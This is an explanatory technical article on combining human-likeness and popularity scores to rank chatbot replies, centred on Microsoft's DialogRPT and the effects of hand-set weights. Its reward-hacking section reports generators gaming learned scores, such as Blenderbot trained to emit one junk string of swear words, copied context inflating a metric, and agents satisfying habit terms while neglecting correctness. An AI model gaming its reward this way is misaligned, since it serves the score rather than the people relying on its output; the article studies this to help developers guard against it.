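# Combining human-likeness and preference scores to rank a conversational model's replies, and the risks of hand-set weights

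## How a conversational model's replies are scored and chosen

A conversational model is a language model that reads a conversation and writes the next reply. It picks each word partly at random, so it can write many different replies to the same message, and their quality varies a good deal. Some chat systems therefore have the conversational model, called the *generator*, write several candidate replies. A *ranker*, which may be another model or only a formula, then puts them in order, and the system sends the top one.

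The ranker usually takes more than one quality into account. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that no single signal captures everything developers want, so developers collect several and merge them into one number. Each signal is a *criterion score*, the output of a separate model or check that rates a reply on one quality. Two kinds matter most here. A *human-likeness score* estimates how likely a reply is to be a real person's reply to this message, rather than a random or machine-written one. A *preference score* predicts how well people will receive the reply, for example how many upvotes it would get.

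Suppose a user writes, "I failed my driving test this morning." The generator samples a handful of replies, among them these two:

- Reply A: "Oh no, sorry. Was it the parking again?"
- Reply B: "Failing a test is a common experience. Here are five strategies for success."

The human-likeness model gives reply A 0.90 and reply B 0.20. The preference model gives A 0.50 and B 0.95, perhaps because readers tend to upvote advice. (All the scores in these worked examples are invented.) The two models rank the replies in opposite orders, so someone has to choose a formula that combines their scores.

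### Learning a score from pairs

Most criterion scores come from comparisons between two replies to the same message, partly because raw popularity is a poor measure of quality. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced Microsoft's ranking system DialogRPT in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. They point out that a dull comment in a busy forum can collect more votes than a good one in a quiet forum, and that early comments collect more than late ones. Comparing two replies posted to the same comment within an hour of each other removes much of that distortion.

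Each training example holds a message, a better reply and a worse reply. Depending on the criterion, the better reply may be the one with more upvotes, the real human reply rather than a fake, or the one a paid annotator picked. As Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the winning reply only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

The scoring model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, h, which can take any value. Training connects h to the comparisons through a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

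P(better reply wins) = σ(h_better − h_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the *sigmoid*, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 going to 0.5. The *pairwise loss* is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. If the better reply has h = 1.5 and the worse one h = 0.5, the gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Reducing the loss raises the better reply's h and lowers the worse reply's h, and the effect is strongest for pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

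When DialogRPT scores a new reply, it has no second reply's h to subtract, so it applies the sigmoid to h alone. An h of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and an h of −2 gives 0.12. DialogRPT's developers treat this score as a probability.

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two values of h, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. Lambert makes this point explicitly, as do Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The sigmoid of each h does change, however. This is harmless when replies are ranked by that score alone, because their order stays the same, but it can matter when a formula combines several scores. For example, two replies might have human-likeness scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and preference values of h = 0 and h = 1. The sigmoid turns the preference values into 0.50 and 0.73, and multiplying these by the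 human-likeness scores gives 0.45 and 0.44, so the first reply wins narrowly. Subtracting 3 from both values of h leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, but the products become 0.04 and 0.07, so the second reply wins.

### Why the scores come from separate models

A single model of overall quality would avoid the problem of merging scores, but the data to train it is hard to find. Gao, Zhang and colleagues argue that one annotator cannot label how engaging a reply is, because that takes something closer to a large collective vote, and that labelling conversations on that scale costs too much. Reddit users had already cast such votes, so the researchers could build a training set of 133 million pairs from the site.

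But those users had voted on replies that people wrote, so a model trained on their votes has not been trained to detect the faults of machine-written text, such as replies that ignore the message. To catch these, DialogRPT needs its human-likeness model, which is trained on real replies paired with random or machine-written ones. DialogRPT's developers also asked people to compare machine-written replies directly, but only for 1,000 pairs, with five judges for each. That is enough data to fit a handful of weights but probably too little to train a scoring model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that, in a synthetic setting, scoring models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance.

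Other criteria can be scored even more cheaply, without paid annotators. An answer key can check a sum, unit tests can check a program, and a word count can check brevity.

### Merging the scores

The most common rule is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each criterion score by a *weight* and adds the results. With equal weights of 0.5, Reply A to the driving-test message gets 0.70 and Reply B gets 0.58. With a weight of 0.2 on human-likeness and 0.8 on preference, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.80. The winner changes from B to A when the weight on human-likeness rises above about 0.39, even though the replies themselves are the same.

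Under a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Developers sometimes want this, but *FACES* (2026), a paper on emotional-support conversation, points out that a model can score so well on understanding the user's state that the total hides a poor choice of what to say. Weighted sums are also sensitive to scale, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns. If one score varies between 0 and 1 and another between −10 and 10, the second determines nearly every decision when the weights are equal. A standard remedy is to rescale the scores to the same average and spread before adding them.

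A *product* multiplies the scores instead. Reply A gets 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 and Reply B gets 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. B ranks lower despite its high preference score, because a score near zero on either criterion brings the product close to zero. Multiplying the product by a weight does not change the ranking, since it scales every reply's total equally. DialogRPT puts its weights inside one of the factors, multiplying human-likeness by a weighted sum of popularity scores.

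A product of scores is sensitive to noise in any one of them. If a scoring model mistakenly gives a reply 0.05 instead of 0.10, the product halves, however good the other scores are. In an equally weighted sum of two scores, the same error lowers the total by 0.025. *FACES* gives this oversensitivity as a reason not to multiply all the scores together.

A *threshold* discards every reply that scores below a cut-off on one criterion and ranks the rest on another. If the cut-off for human-likeness is 0.30, Reply B is discarded and A wins. If the cut-off is 0.15, both remain and B wins on preference. Human-likeness above the cut-off doesn't affect the ranking. The rule suits qualities such as safety, where developers care more about excluding bad replies than about distinguishing between good ones. However, a cut-off of 0.30 excludes a reply that scores 0.29 and keeps one that scores 0.31, despite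 the small difference between them.

A *gate* gives credit for one criterion only if the reply satisfies another. Suppose that a user asks a maths question and the developer wants replies that are correct and, if possible, brief. One reply is right but long, and another is short but wrong. A plain average gives each of them half a point. Li and colleagues use this gate instead, where each score is 0 or 1:

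combined score = correct × (1 + λ × brief) / (1 + λ)

The number λ sets how much brevity counts. With λ = 1, the correct but long reply gets 0.5 and the short but wrong one gets 0. The table compares this gate with the average and the minimum of the two scores.

| Reply | Average | Minimum | Gate (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correct nor brief | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief but wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
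| Correct but long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and brief | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum is stricter than the gate, since it gives a correct but long reply a score of 0. When every score is 0 or 1, a product gives the same values as the minimum, which is presumably why *SAIL-RL* (2025) describes its product of three scores as a logical gate. The gate in the table differs from this because it treats the two criteria unequally, and the developer has to decide which comes first.

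### Choosing a reply or changing the generator

One of the two ways a developer can use the combined score is *best-of-n*, in which the generator writes n replies, the ranker scores them, and the system sends the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this leaves the underlying model unmodified. Turning off the ranker therefore restores the old behaviour.

The other way is to train the generator on the score. In *reinforcement learning*, the generator writes replies to a large stock of messages, the score serves as a reward, and an algorithm changes the generator so that high-reward replies become more probable. Researchers call a scoring model in this role a *reward model*. One widely used algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of replies to each message, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard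 deviation. Replies above the average become more likely and replies below it less likely. Then the changed generator writes new replies and the cycle repeats. Developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the generator drifts away from its starting version:

objective = average reward − β × KL(current generator ‖ starting generator)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two generators' reply probabilities are, and β sets how much the difference costs.

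Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train on ranked pairs of replies without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Their method, DPO, keeps the pairwise loss from above but replaces h with

β × log(probability of the reply now / probability of the reply at the start)

Reducing the loss therefore raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other one, with larger adjustments where the generator's implied ordering is wrong. A combined score can still influence this training, because people need not have ranked the pairs. Lambert describes datasets whose builders paired the highest-rated reply to each prompt with a lower-rated one. If a combined score supplied the ratings, its weights determined which reply was preferred.

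### Reward hacking

Every learned score has errors, and selecting for a high score partly selects for errors in the reply's favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton work through the simplest case, in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A reply that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, and the other point comes from noise. In this case a higher score still means a better reply on average, but by less than the score suggests. The problem is worse when an unusual kind of reply gets a high score for a bad reason.

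Best-of-n rarely finds such replies. If the generator produces one such reply in 10,000 samples, choosing among 16 replies will turn one up for roughly one message in 600. Reinforcement learning draws many samples, and when one exploits the flaw and earns a high reward, that kind of reply becomes more probable, so it turns up more often and earns more reward. Li and colleagues describe this pattern in their own runs, where behaviours that the starting model almost never showed came to dominate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compare the two methods by their KL divergence from the plain generator. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning starts each step from where the previous one ended, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

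Best-of-n still carries risk because, as Liu and colleagues observe, a larger n makes the scoring model's errors easier to find. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that best-of-n and training looked much more alike when compared at the same measured score than at the same distance from the starting model. Training exploits a flaw more heavily mainly because it can continue for longer and because its effects remain in the generator.

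*Reward hacking* occurs when a measured score rises through behaviour that does not serve, or even harms, what the score was meant to measure. Li and colleagues use a formal definition from earlier work, in which a score and a true goal form a hackable pair if one possible generator can beat another on the score but do worse on the goal. For merged scores they set a stricter test, under which every generator with the highest possible merged score must do worse on the true goal than some other generator.

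A merged score can fail that test even if each part measures something the developer wants, because one part may be easier to score well on than another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training AI agents, describes a reward with one term for correctness and four for good working habits, such as avoiding redundant steps. Looking like a good agent is often easier than getting the answer right, so a model can score well on the four habit terms while neglecting correctness. The weighted sum allows this because it counts each term regardless of the others. A gate on correctness would prevent this, but only as far as the correctness score can be trusted.

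## DialogRPT: human-likeness multiplied by predicted popularity

DialogRPT, short for Dialog Ranking Pretrained Transformers, is a set of models that Microsoft Research released in 2020 to rank a conversational model's replies. Generators at the time often wrote replies that fitted the message but gave the other person little to respond to, such as "Me too!". To rank such replies lower, Gao and colleagues trained DialogRPT on Reddit users' reactions. Some of the models predict how popular a reply would be, and others estimate how likely it is to be a real person's reply to the message. DialogRPT multiplies the two kinds of score.

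An example in Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT* code release generates replies with DialoGPT, an earlier Microsoft model trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. For the message "Can we restart 2020?", DialoGPT gave the highest probability to the reply "Yes, we can." The model that predicts upvotes gave that reply a score of 0.302, ranking it sixth. It ranked "I think we should go back to the beginning, and start from the beginning." first, with a score of 0.431.

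### Three measures of popularity

Comments on Reddit form a tree, in which people can answer any comment and vote it up or down. Gao and colleagues treat the chain of comments above a reply as its context, and they measure the reaction to the reply in three ways:

- *Width* is the number of direct answers to the reply.
- *Depth* is the length of the longest chain of comments below it.
- *Updown* is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes.

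If three people answer a reply and one of their answers gets an answer, the reply has a Width of 3 and a Depth of 2. If it also has 17 upvotes and 3 downvotes, its Updown is 14. Width and Depth are strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.86), since both count answers. Updown correlates only weakly with them (0.35 and 0.33), perhaps because people who agree with a comment often upvote it without writing an answer.

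DialogRPT has a separate model for each measure. The table gives the three preference scores for five replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing).

| Reply | Width | Depth | Updown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me too! | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.171 |
| It's super useful and more and more powerful! | 0.054 | 0.164 | 0.296 |
| Can you tell me how it works? | 0.644 | 0.696 | 0.348 |
| Can anyone recommend a nice review paper? | 0.687 | 0.562 | 0.332 |
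| Here's a free textbook (URL) … | 0.319 | 0.409 | 0.612 |

The questions score highest on Width and Depth, and the offer of a textbook scores highest on Updown, so the choice of measure largely determines what kind of reply a chatbot will send. When the researchers deleted the "(URL)" marker, the textbook reply's score fell only slightly, which they take as evidence that the model does not simply react to links. The small drop also means that a chatbot could get nearly the same score for offering a textbook it does not have. The feedback models learned only from replies people wrote, and most people who offered a textbook on Reddit presumably had one.

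### The training pairs

The 133 million training pairs include data for both kinds of model. About 88 million compare two human replies by their feedback: 22.3 million for Width, 25.1 million for Depth and 40.7 million for Updown. The other 46 million or so compare a human reply with a fake one. All the data dates from 2011 and 2012.

Gao and colleagues used several rules so that a pair's outcome would depend only on the replies. Both replies answer the same comment and were posted at most an hour apart. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes can only be the worse one in a pair. The better reply has to lead by a minimum gap, because a difference of one or two votes could easily be luck.

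It is not entirely clear whether the gap applied to training. Gao and colleagues list it among the rules for building pairs, but in the code release Microsoft Research describes it as a validation filter, "not applied to training". The filter requires a lead of 20 for Updown and 4 for Width and Depth, and the two replies must also be half the ranking apart. If the code release is right, the researchers trained the models on many near-ties and measured their accuracy on the clear cases.

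On such pairs from 2013, the models picked the more popular reply about 75% of the time for Width, 70% for Depth and 68% for Updown. Guessing would give 50%. A simple method that averages the past popularity of each word in a reply reached 57% to 60%, and ranking by length alone reached 60% for Width. Ranking by the probability DialoGPT assigns to a reply did no better than guessing, which supports using a separate ranker. Accuracy would probably be lower on pairs closer in popularity.

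The rules cannot remove every distortion. When two comments are posted within an hour of each other, the earlier one still has an advantage, and a prominent comment gets more votes partly because more people see it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that social influence and differences in visibility may remain after pairing.

### What the human-likeness model learned

The human-likeness model was trained on pairs of real and fake replies. In 40.7 million pairs, the fake was a human reply taken at random from elsewhere in the data. In the other 5.3 million, DialoGPT wrote the fake, picking each word from a short list of the most probable ones. People sometimes mistake DialoGPT's replies for human ones, so the researchers used only highly rated human replies as the real examples in the DialoGPT pairs.

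Since people wrote the random replies too, a model trained on them learns whether a reply fits the message but little about whether it sounds like a person. Microsoft Research's model card, *DialogRPT-human-vs-rand*, gives example scores for replies to "I love NLP!". "He is a great basketball player." gets 0.027, although anyone could have written it, while "Me too!" gets 0.631 and "Can you tell me how it works?" gets 0.754.

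The model's ability to recognize a fitting reply carried over reasonably well to conversations from outside Reddit. Gao and colleagues mixed one real reply with 19 random ones and checked whether the model ranked the real one first, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. The model did so for 62% of the messages in DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, 55% of those from Twitter, and 48% of those in PersonaChat, in which people chat while playing an assigned character.

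The released version of DialogRPT uses separate models to detect random replies and machine-written ones. Microsoft Research reports an accuracy of about 98% for detecting machine-written replies, but tested that model only on Reddit.

### From a rule of probability to a product

Gao and colleagues justify multiplication with a standard rule of probability. They want a reply that is both human-like and preferred, and for any context

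P(preferred and human-like) = P(preferred | human-like) × P(human-like)

The vertical bar means "given that". The rule is exact. For example, if half of the candidate replies are human-like, and people prefer 40% of those, then 20% of the candidates are both human-like and preferred.

The researchers then replace each probability with a model's score. For the second factor they use the human-likeness score. For the first they use the feedback models, which only ever compared human replies with each other, so it is natural to read their scores as conditional on a reply being human-like. (One printed equation sets the feedback score equal to the joint probability instead. Taken literally, that would count human-likeness twice, but the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.)

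There are three feedback scores, and the rule of probability does not say how to merge them. Here the researchers say that they "assume that a linear combination exists", which gives the full formula:

combined score = human-likeness × (w₁ × Width score + w₂ × Depth score + w₃ × Updown score)

With weights of one third each and the random-reply model for human-likeness, the published scores give 0.754 × 0.563 = 0.42 for "Can you tell me how it works?" and 0.631 × 0.082 = 0.05 for "Me too!" The two replies fit the message about equally well, so popularity accounts for most of the difference.

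The argument from probability does not extend to the weighted sum, because a weighted sum of three probabilities is not generally the probability of any event. One of the weights that the researchers later fitted to human choices is also negative. Even with a single feedback score, the derivation has a gap.

### The arbitrary constant

For the product to be a probability, each factor must be a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a feedback model's score σ(h) is the probability that the reply beats a rival whose raw output is zero. Training doesn't determine what kind of reply that rival would be, because adding the same constant to h for every reply in a context leaves the pairwise loss unchanged. The constant could even differ between contexts, since each training pair contains replies to the same context.

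In the earlier example of such a shift, reply X had a human-likeness score of 0.9 and h = 0, and reply Y had a score of 0.6 and h = 1. The table adds a shift in the other direction and the ratio of the two preference scores.

| Added to both h values | Product for X | Product for Y | Y's preference score divided by X's |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.857 | 0.589 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.439 | 1.46 |
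| −3 | 0.043 | 0.072 | 2.51 |

All three rows fit the training pairs equally well. X's human-likeness score is 1.5 times Y's, so Y wins only if its preference score is more than 1.5 times X's. The gap in h is always 1, but the ratio between the preference scores depends on where the two values of h lie. When h is high, both preference scores are close to 1 and human-likeness decides the winner. When h is very low, σ(h) is roughly e^h, so each extra point of h multiplies the preference score by almost e, or about 2.7. The constant therefore acts as a hidden weight on popularity. In this example, subtracting only about 0.11 changes the winner.

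Fitting the weights cannot fully fix this. When there is only one feedback score, its weight does not affect the ranking of the replies. With three, fitting can change how much each feedback model counts relative to the others, but it cannot correct a shift that varies between messages. The human-likeness score has the same weakness if its model was trained with the same pairwise loss, as the researchers' description suggests.

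It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. One network scores every message, so its zero point may be fairly steady. For DialoGPT's replies, the product also matched people's choices better than the popularity scores alone. But that result comes from the particular models Microsoft trained, and another training run could fit the pairs just as well and give a different ranking.

A simple fix for one feedback score is to multiply by e^h instead of σ(h). Adding a constant c to the h of every reply to a message then multiplies all their totals by e^c, so their order does not change. Developers can also measure each reply's h relative to that of a reference reply to the same message.

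### How the models do on each other's tests

Gao and colleagues ran every model on every kind of pair. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model chose correctly.

| Test pairs | Width model | Depth model | Updown model | Human-likeness model, random fakes only | Human-likeness model, random and generated fakes | Product (ensemble) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.764 | 0.749 | 0.659 | 0.558 | 0.560 | 0.746 |
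| Depth | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.602 | 0.552 | 0.558 | 0.675 |
| Updown | 0.601 | 0.588 | 0.683 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.666 |
| Human vs. random | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.526 | 0.843 | 0.864 | 0.758 |
| Human vs. generated | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.413 | 0.880 | 0.821 |

An accuracy of 0.413 is worse than chance. The human-likeness model trained only to tell human replies from random ones gave the machine-written reply the higher score in 59% of pairs. This makes sense if the model measures how well a reply fits the message, since DialoGPT stays close to the message while people joke and change the subject. Gao and colleagues note that human judges in an earlier study also rated DialoGPT highly for relevance. Adding DialoGPT's replies to the training data raised the accuracy to 0.880 without any loss on random replies.

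The feedback models barely beat chance at spotting random replies, which is a strong practical reason not to rank on popularity alone. A joke that would be popular anywhere can score highly as a reply to an unrelated message. The same models were somewhat better at telling DialoGPT's replies from human ones, scoring 0.644 to 0.667, even though they had never trained on machine-written text. The researchers suggest this is because DialoGPT's replies were less engaging.

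Using only highly rated human replies as real examples might have taught the human-likeness model to detect popularity. Multiplying the two scores would then have counted popularity twice. The table shows little sign of this, because adding those pairs hardly changed the model's accuracy on the three feedback tests.

The product is not the best on any test but does reasonably well on all of them. The weights behind the last column vary by test. For each feedback test, the researchers gave the matching feedback measure a weight of 1 and the others 0, and for the two tests with fake replies they gave each measure a weight of one third. Multiplying by human-likeness lowered performance on the feedback tests by two or three percentage points. Multiplying by popularity lowered it by about six points on machine-written replies and eleven on random ones. These losses may well be acceptable in a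 ranker that has to handle every kind of bad reply, but we can't tell from the table because each test contains only one kind.

### A detector for one generator's faults

The jump from 0.413 to 0.880 also shows how much a human-likeness score depends on the fakes used in training. A classifier learns whatever differences separate the real examples from the fake ones. DialoGPT generated these fakes by choosing only from its most probable options, so the differences might include blandness, a typical length or the absence of rare words. The test replies also came from DialoGPT, so a model could reach 0.880 using those signs alone.

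The classifier could give high human-likeness scores to a different generator that invents facts or contradicts what it said earlier but has none of DialoGPT's habits. It could even fail to recognize DialoGPT's own replies as machine-written if the model picked words by a different method. It could also score a polite, well-punctuated human reply below a typical Reddit comment, because its examples of human replies all come from Reddit.

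The test also differs from the use because it compares a person's reply with a machine's, whereas in best-of-n a machine writes every candidate. A perfect detector would score them all near zero, and the product would then depend on tiny differences between those scores. A ranker must measure which machine-written reply comes closest to what a person would say, and a detector does this only to the extent that its judgements are graded. Greater accuracy at telling people from machines could therefore make the score less useful for ranking.

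### Tests by other researchers

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 automatic measures of reply quality with human ratings on ten sets of conversations. On the six sets that include a human reply for reference, DialogRPT's correlation with the ratings of individual replies ranged from −0.06 to 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The best measure on each set reached between 0.34 and 0.57. DialogRPT did better, at 0.49, on a set that mixed human replies with those of a simple generator, which is close to the task its human-likeness model was trained on. On replies from generative systems as a group, its correlation was −0.08.

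DialogRPT was much better at comparing whole systems than at scoring single replies. On one set, its correlation was 0.17 for single replies but 0.57 for the averages of 11 systems. Averaging over many replies removes much of the noise. A ranker cannot benefit from this, because it has to choose between individual replies.

Reply length may explain part of the weak result. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) uses rank correlations to compare DialogRPT's scores with human ratings and with reply length.

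| Conversations | With human ratings | With length |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| TopicalChat | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| DailyDialog | 0.03 | 0.36 |

In every case the score was more closely related to length than to quality. The training data is a likely cause, since length alone predicted Width with 60% accuracy on Reddit. The two studies are not fully independent, because Durmus and colleagues used code from Yeh and colleagues for their dialogue experiments.

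Neither study tested DialogRPT on choosing among candidate replies, the task it was built for. *MERCY* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) did, using several sets of candidates, and measured how often human judges had accepted the top-ranked reply.

| Candidates | Random choice | DialogRPT | Best other existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, half of them deliberate misfits | 49.4 | 38.8 | 99.7 |
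| From four generators, trained judges | 58.4 | 51.5 | 63.0 |
| From four generators, online judges | 62.5 | 60.3 | 71.9 |
| From chatbots in conversation with people | 48.2 | 49.7 | 53.0 |

DialogRPT did worse than random choice on three of the four sets and about the same on the fourth. Its most striking result was on human-written candidates, where it scored more than ten points below chance. The replies that don't fit in that set share vocabulary and subject matter with the message, whereas the random replies in DialogRPT's training usually do not. A model that relies on shared subject matter would have trouble with such replies, but that would explain a score near chance, not one so far below it. On the replies from chatbots in live conversation, the best existing method beat random choice by only five points.

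These tests are somewhat unfair to DialogRPT because the judges rated whether a reply was good or appropriate, while most of DialogRPT's models predict what Reddit users will vote for or answer. A witty and slightly irrelevant comment can do very well on Reddit. But a developer who uses DialogRPT to rank a chatbot's replies is assuming that replies popular on Reddit are also good or appropriate, and that assumption mostly failed on these conversations. The candidates in Ghazarian and colleagues' machine-written sets also came from generators other than DialoGPT, so the results fit the concern about a detector tied to one generator. They do not prove it, because the study reports only the combined ranking and a fault in any part could have caused the failure.

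### Training a generator on the score

Gao and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that developers could use the ranking score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Baheti and colleagues (2023) partly did this in *Leftover Lunch*, where they trained generators of Reddit replies with a reward that included DialogRPT's models of engagement and upvotes. Others have since trained on different human-likeness scores. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026), for instance, uses GRPO with a reward that adds a weighted human-likeness score to a strict signal for replies that pass on every dimension.

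*Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence of how training on such scores can go wrong. The researchers trained Blenderbot, a capable generator of the time, to maximise each of several automatic quality scores separately. One of these was ATT, a human-likeness score that four of DialogRPT's five authors had published in 2021. The training had no penalty for drifting away from the original Blenderbot. Each run lasted 7,500 updates, and the researchers repeated it ten times and kept the run with the highest reward.

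With ATT as the reward, Blenderbot ended up giving the same reply to every message. On PersonaChat, that reply was a meaningless string of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words. It scored 0.813 on ATT, while human replies averaged 0.0024 and the original Blenderbot's averaged 0.0006. On DailyDialog, the fixed reply scored 0.435 and human replies scored 0.0006.

ATT put human replies above Blenderbot's on all three sets of conversations in the study, so it ordered ordinary text correctly. It failed on text that neither people nor normal generators produce. Best-of-n with an unmodified Blenderbot would almost never have produced such a string, but reinforcement learning found one and then repeated it. The tiny scores for real human replies also show why multiplying by a score like this is risky. If one odd candidate gets 0.8 and every sensible one gets less than 0.01, no plausible difference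 in popularity will rank a sensible one first.

Merging several scores might make this kind of exploitation harder, since a reply would have to take advantage of flaws in all of them at once. Deriu and colleagues tested one merged score, USR Full, which combines a model of fluent wording with one of how well a reply matches its context. Training against it produced replies that scored below human ones on two of the three sets of conversations and barely above them on the third (7.54 against 7.51). The researchers say USR Full seemed more resistant than the other scores.

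That resistance was partly an accident of the search. Copies of the conversation so far, submitted as the reply, got USR Full scores between 8.9 and 9.6, well above human replies on every set. Copied text is fluent and matches its context perfectly, so it does well on both parts of the score. ATT was the only score in the study that copying did not inflate.

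## What DialogRPT's weights mean and how much they matter

DialogRPT's formula has a weight for each of its three popularity scores, and Gao and colleagues chose these weights in two ways. In their tests on Reddit data, they set the weights by hand, using either 1 and 0 or one third each. They chose these values to suit the purpose of each test, so the values don't reflect a view about what people want from a reply.

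The researchers also fitted weights to their 1,000 human comparisons of machine-written replies, in which five judges per pair picked the reply they would rather send or receive. The fitted weights were 1.0 for Updown, 0.48 for Depth and −0.50 for Width. Only the ratios between them affect the ranking.

Gao and colleagues report these weights for the weighted sum alone, without the human-likeness factor. They don't say whether the full formula used the same weights or newly fitted ones. They warn that the best values may depend on the test set and the judges' instructions. "Send or receive" covers two questions, since people may enjoy receiving a reply they would never send.

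### How well the formula predicts people's choices

The researchers measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation. They fitted on nine tenths of the pairs, tested on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Ranking rule | Accuracy | Correlation with preference |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT's own probability for the reply | 0.539 (0.033) | 0.082 (0.060) |
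| Weighted sum of the three popularity scores | 0.629 (0.014) | 0.201 (0.019) |
| Human-likeness × Width | 0.749 (0.008) | 0.465 (0.012) |
| Human-likeness × Depth | 0.762 (0.009) | 0.467 (0.013) |
| Human-likeness × Updown | 0.760 (0.008) | 0.470 (0.013) |
| Human-likeness × weighted sum | 0.792 (0.010) | 0.518 (0.015) |

Adding the human-likeness factor to the weighted sum raises accuracy by 16 percentage points. Once the formula includes human-likeness, replacing Updown with the weighted sum raises accuracy by 3 points. Including human-likeness therefore matters much more than how the three popularity scores are weighted.

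The choice of popularity score in the formula also matters little. Gao and colleagues write that Updown correlates best with human preference, but its correlation is only 0.003 higher than Depth's, far less than the standard error, and Depth has the higher accuracy.

The results leave out three comparisons. The first is human-likeness alone. If it already reaches about 0.74, which it might, a single popularity score adds almost nothing. The second is the full formula with equal weights. Without it, it is unclear whether fitting the weights contributed to the 3-point gain or all of it came from using three scores instead of one. The third is a formula that adds human-likeness to the popularity scores instead of multiplying them. The 16-point gain shows that human-likeness helps predict preference, but not that multiplying is better than adding.

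The detector of machine-written text gave DialoGPT's replies scores that varied enough to track people's preferences. This eases the concern, at least for DialoGPT, that such a detector would score all of a generator's candidates nearly the same.

### A weight as an exchange rate

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much one score must change to offset a change in the other. With the fitted weights, raising Depth by 0.10 adds as much to a reply's total as raising Updown by 0.048, while raising Width by 0.10 lowers the total as much as reducing Updown by 0.05. With equal weights, a drop in any score is offset by an equal rise in any other.

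Such a rate is hard to judge by intuition, even for a developer with an opinion on how many upvotes one answer is worth, because DialogRPT's scores are not counts of upvotes or answers. Each score is the sigmoid of a raw output h, so the same step in the score can correspond to different steps in h. Going from 0.45 to 0.55 takes an increase of 0.40 in h, while going from 0.85 to 0.95 takes 1.21. Both steps change the weighted sum by the same amount.

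Human-likeness has no explicit weight in the formula, but it also trades off against the other scores. Because the formula multiplies human-likeness by the weighted sum, a 1% rise in either raises the total by 1%. If a reply has a human-likeness score of 0.75 and a weighted sum of 0.45, the weighted sum has to rise by 0.05 to make up for a 10% fall in human-likeness. If the weighted sum were only 0.15, a rise of 0.017 would be enough.

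A developer who wanted human-likeness to count more could raise it to a power above 1, such as by squaring it. DialogRPT's formula leaves the power at 1, and Gao and colleagues report no test of any other value. So human-likeness, the factor that contributed most to accuracy, in effect has a hand-set weight.

### Why the spread of a score matters

A score affects a ranking only if it differs between the candidates. If every candidate has a Width of 0.40, Width adds the same amount to every total, whatever its weight. A rough measure of a score's influence is its weight multiplied by its *standard deviation*, the typical distance of the candidates' scores from their average.

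The five replies to "I love NLP!" for which Gao and colleagues published popularity scores show how much this can change the picture.

| Score | Standard deviation | Influence with equal weights (1/3) | Fitted weight | Influence with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.279 | 0.093 | −0.50 | −0.139 |
| Depth | 0.242 | 0.081 | 0.48 | 0.116 |
| Updown | 0.144 | 0.048 | 1.00 | 0.144 |

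With equal weights, Updown has about half the influence of Width because the five replies differ less in Updown. The fitted weight for Updown is twice the size of the others, but Updown's influence is then only about the same as Width's. Reading the fitted weights as a list of priorities would wrongly suggest that Updown matters more than Width.

Even multiplying a score's weight by its spread can give a misleading measure of its influence when scores are correlated. Replies with a high Width usually have a high Depth too, and their fitted weights have opposite signs, so their contributions mostly cancel. Across the five replies, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 0.043, less than a third of Updown's. The fitted formula therefore ranks these replies mainly by predicted upvotes.

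The spread also depends on the generator. If nearly every reply it produced contained a question, the candidates would have similar Width and Depth scores, and Updown would determine most rankings under the same weights.

### Ranking the five replies

The table gives each reply's weighted sum. It leaves out human-likeness, which Gao and colleagues did not publish for these replies.

| Reply | Fitted weights | Rank | Equal weights | Rank |
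|---|---|---|---|---|
| Here's a free textbook (URL) in case anyone needs it. | 0.649 | 1 | 0.447 | 3 |
| Can you tell me how it works? | 0.360 | 2 | 0.563 | 1 |
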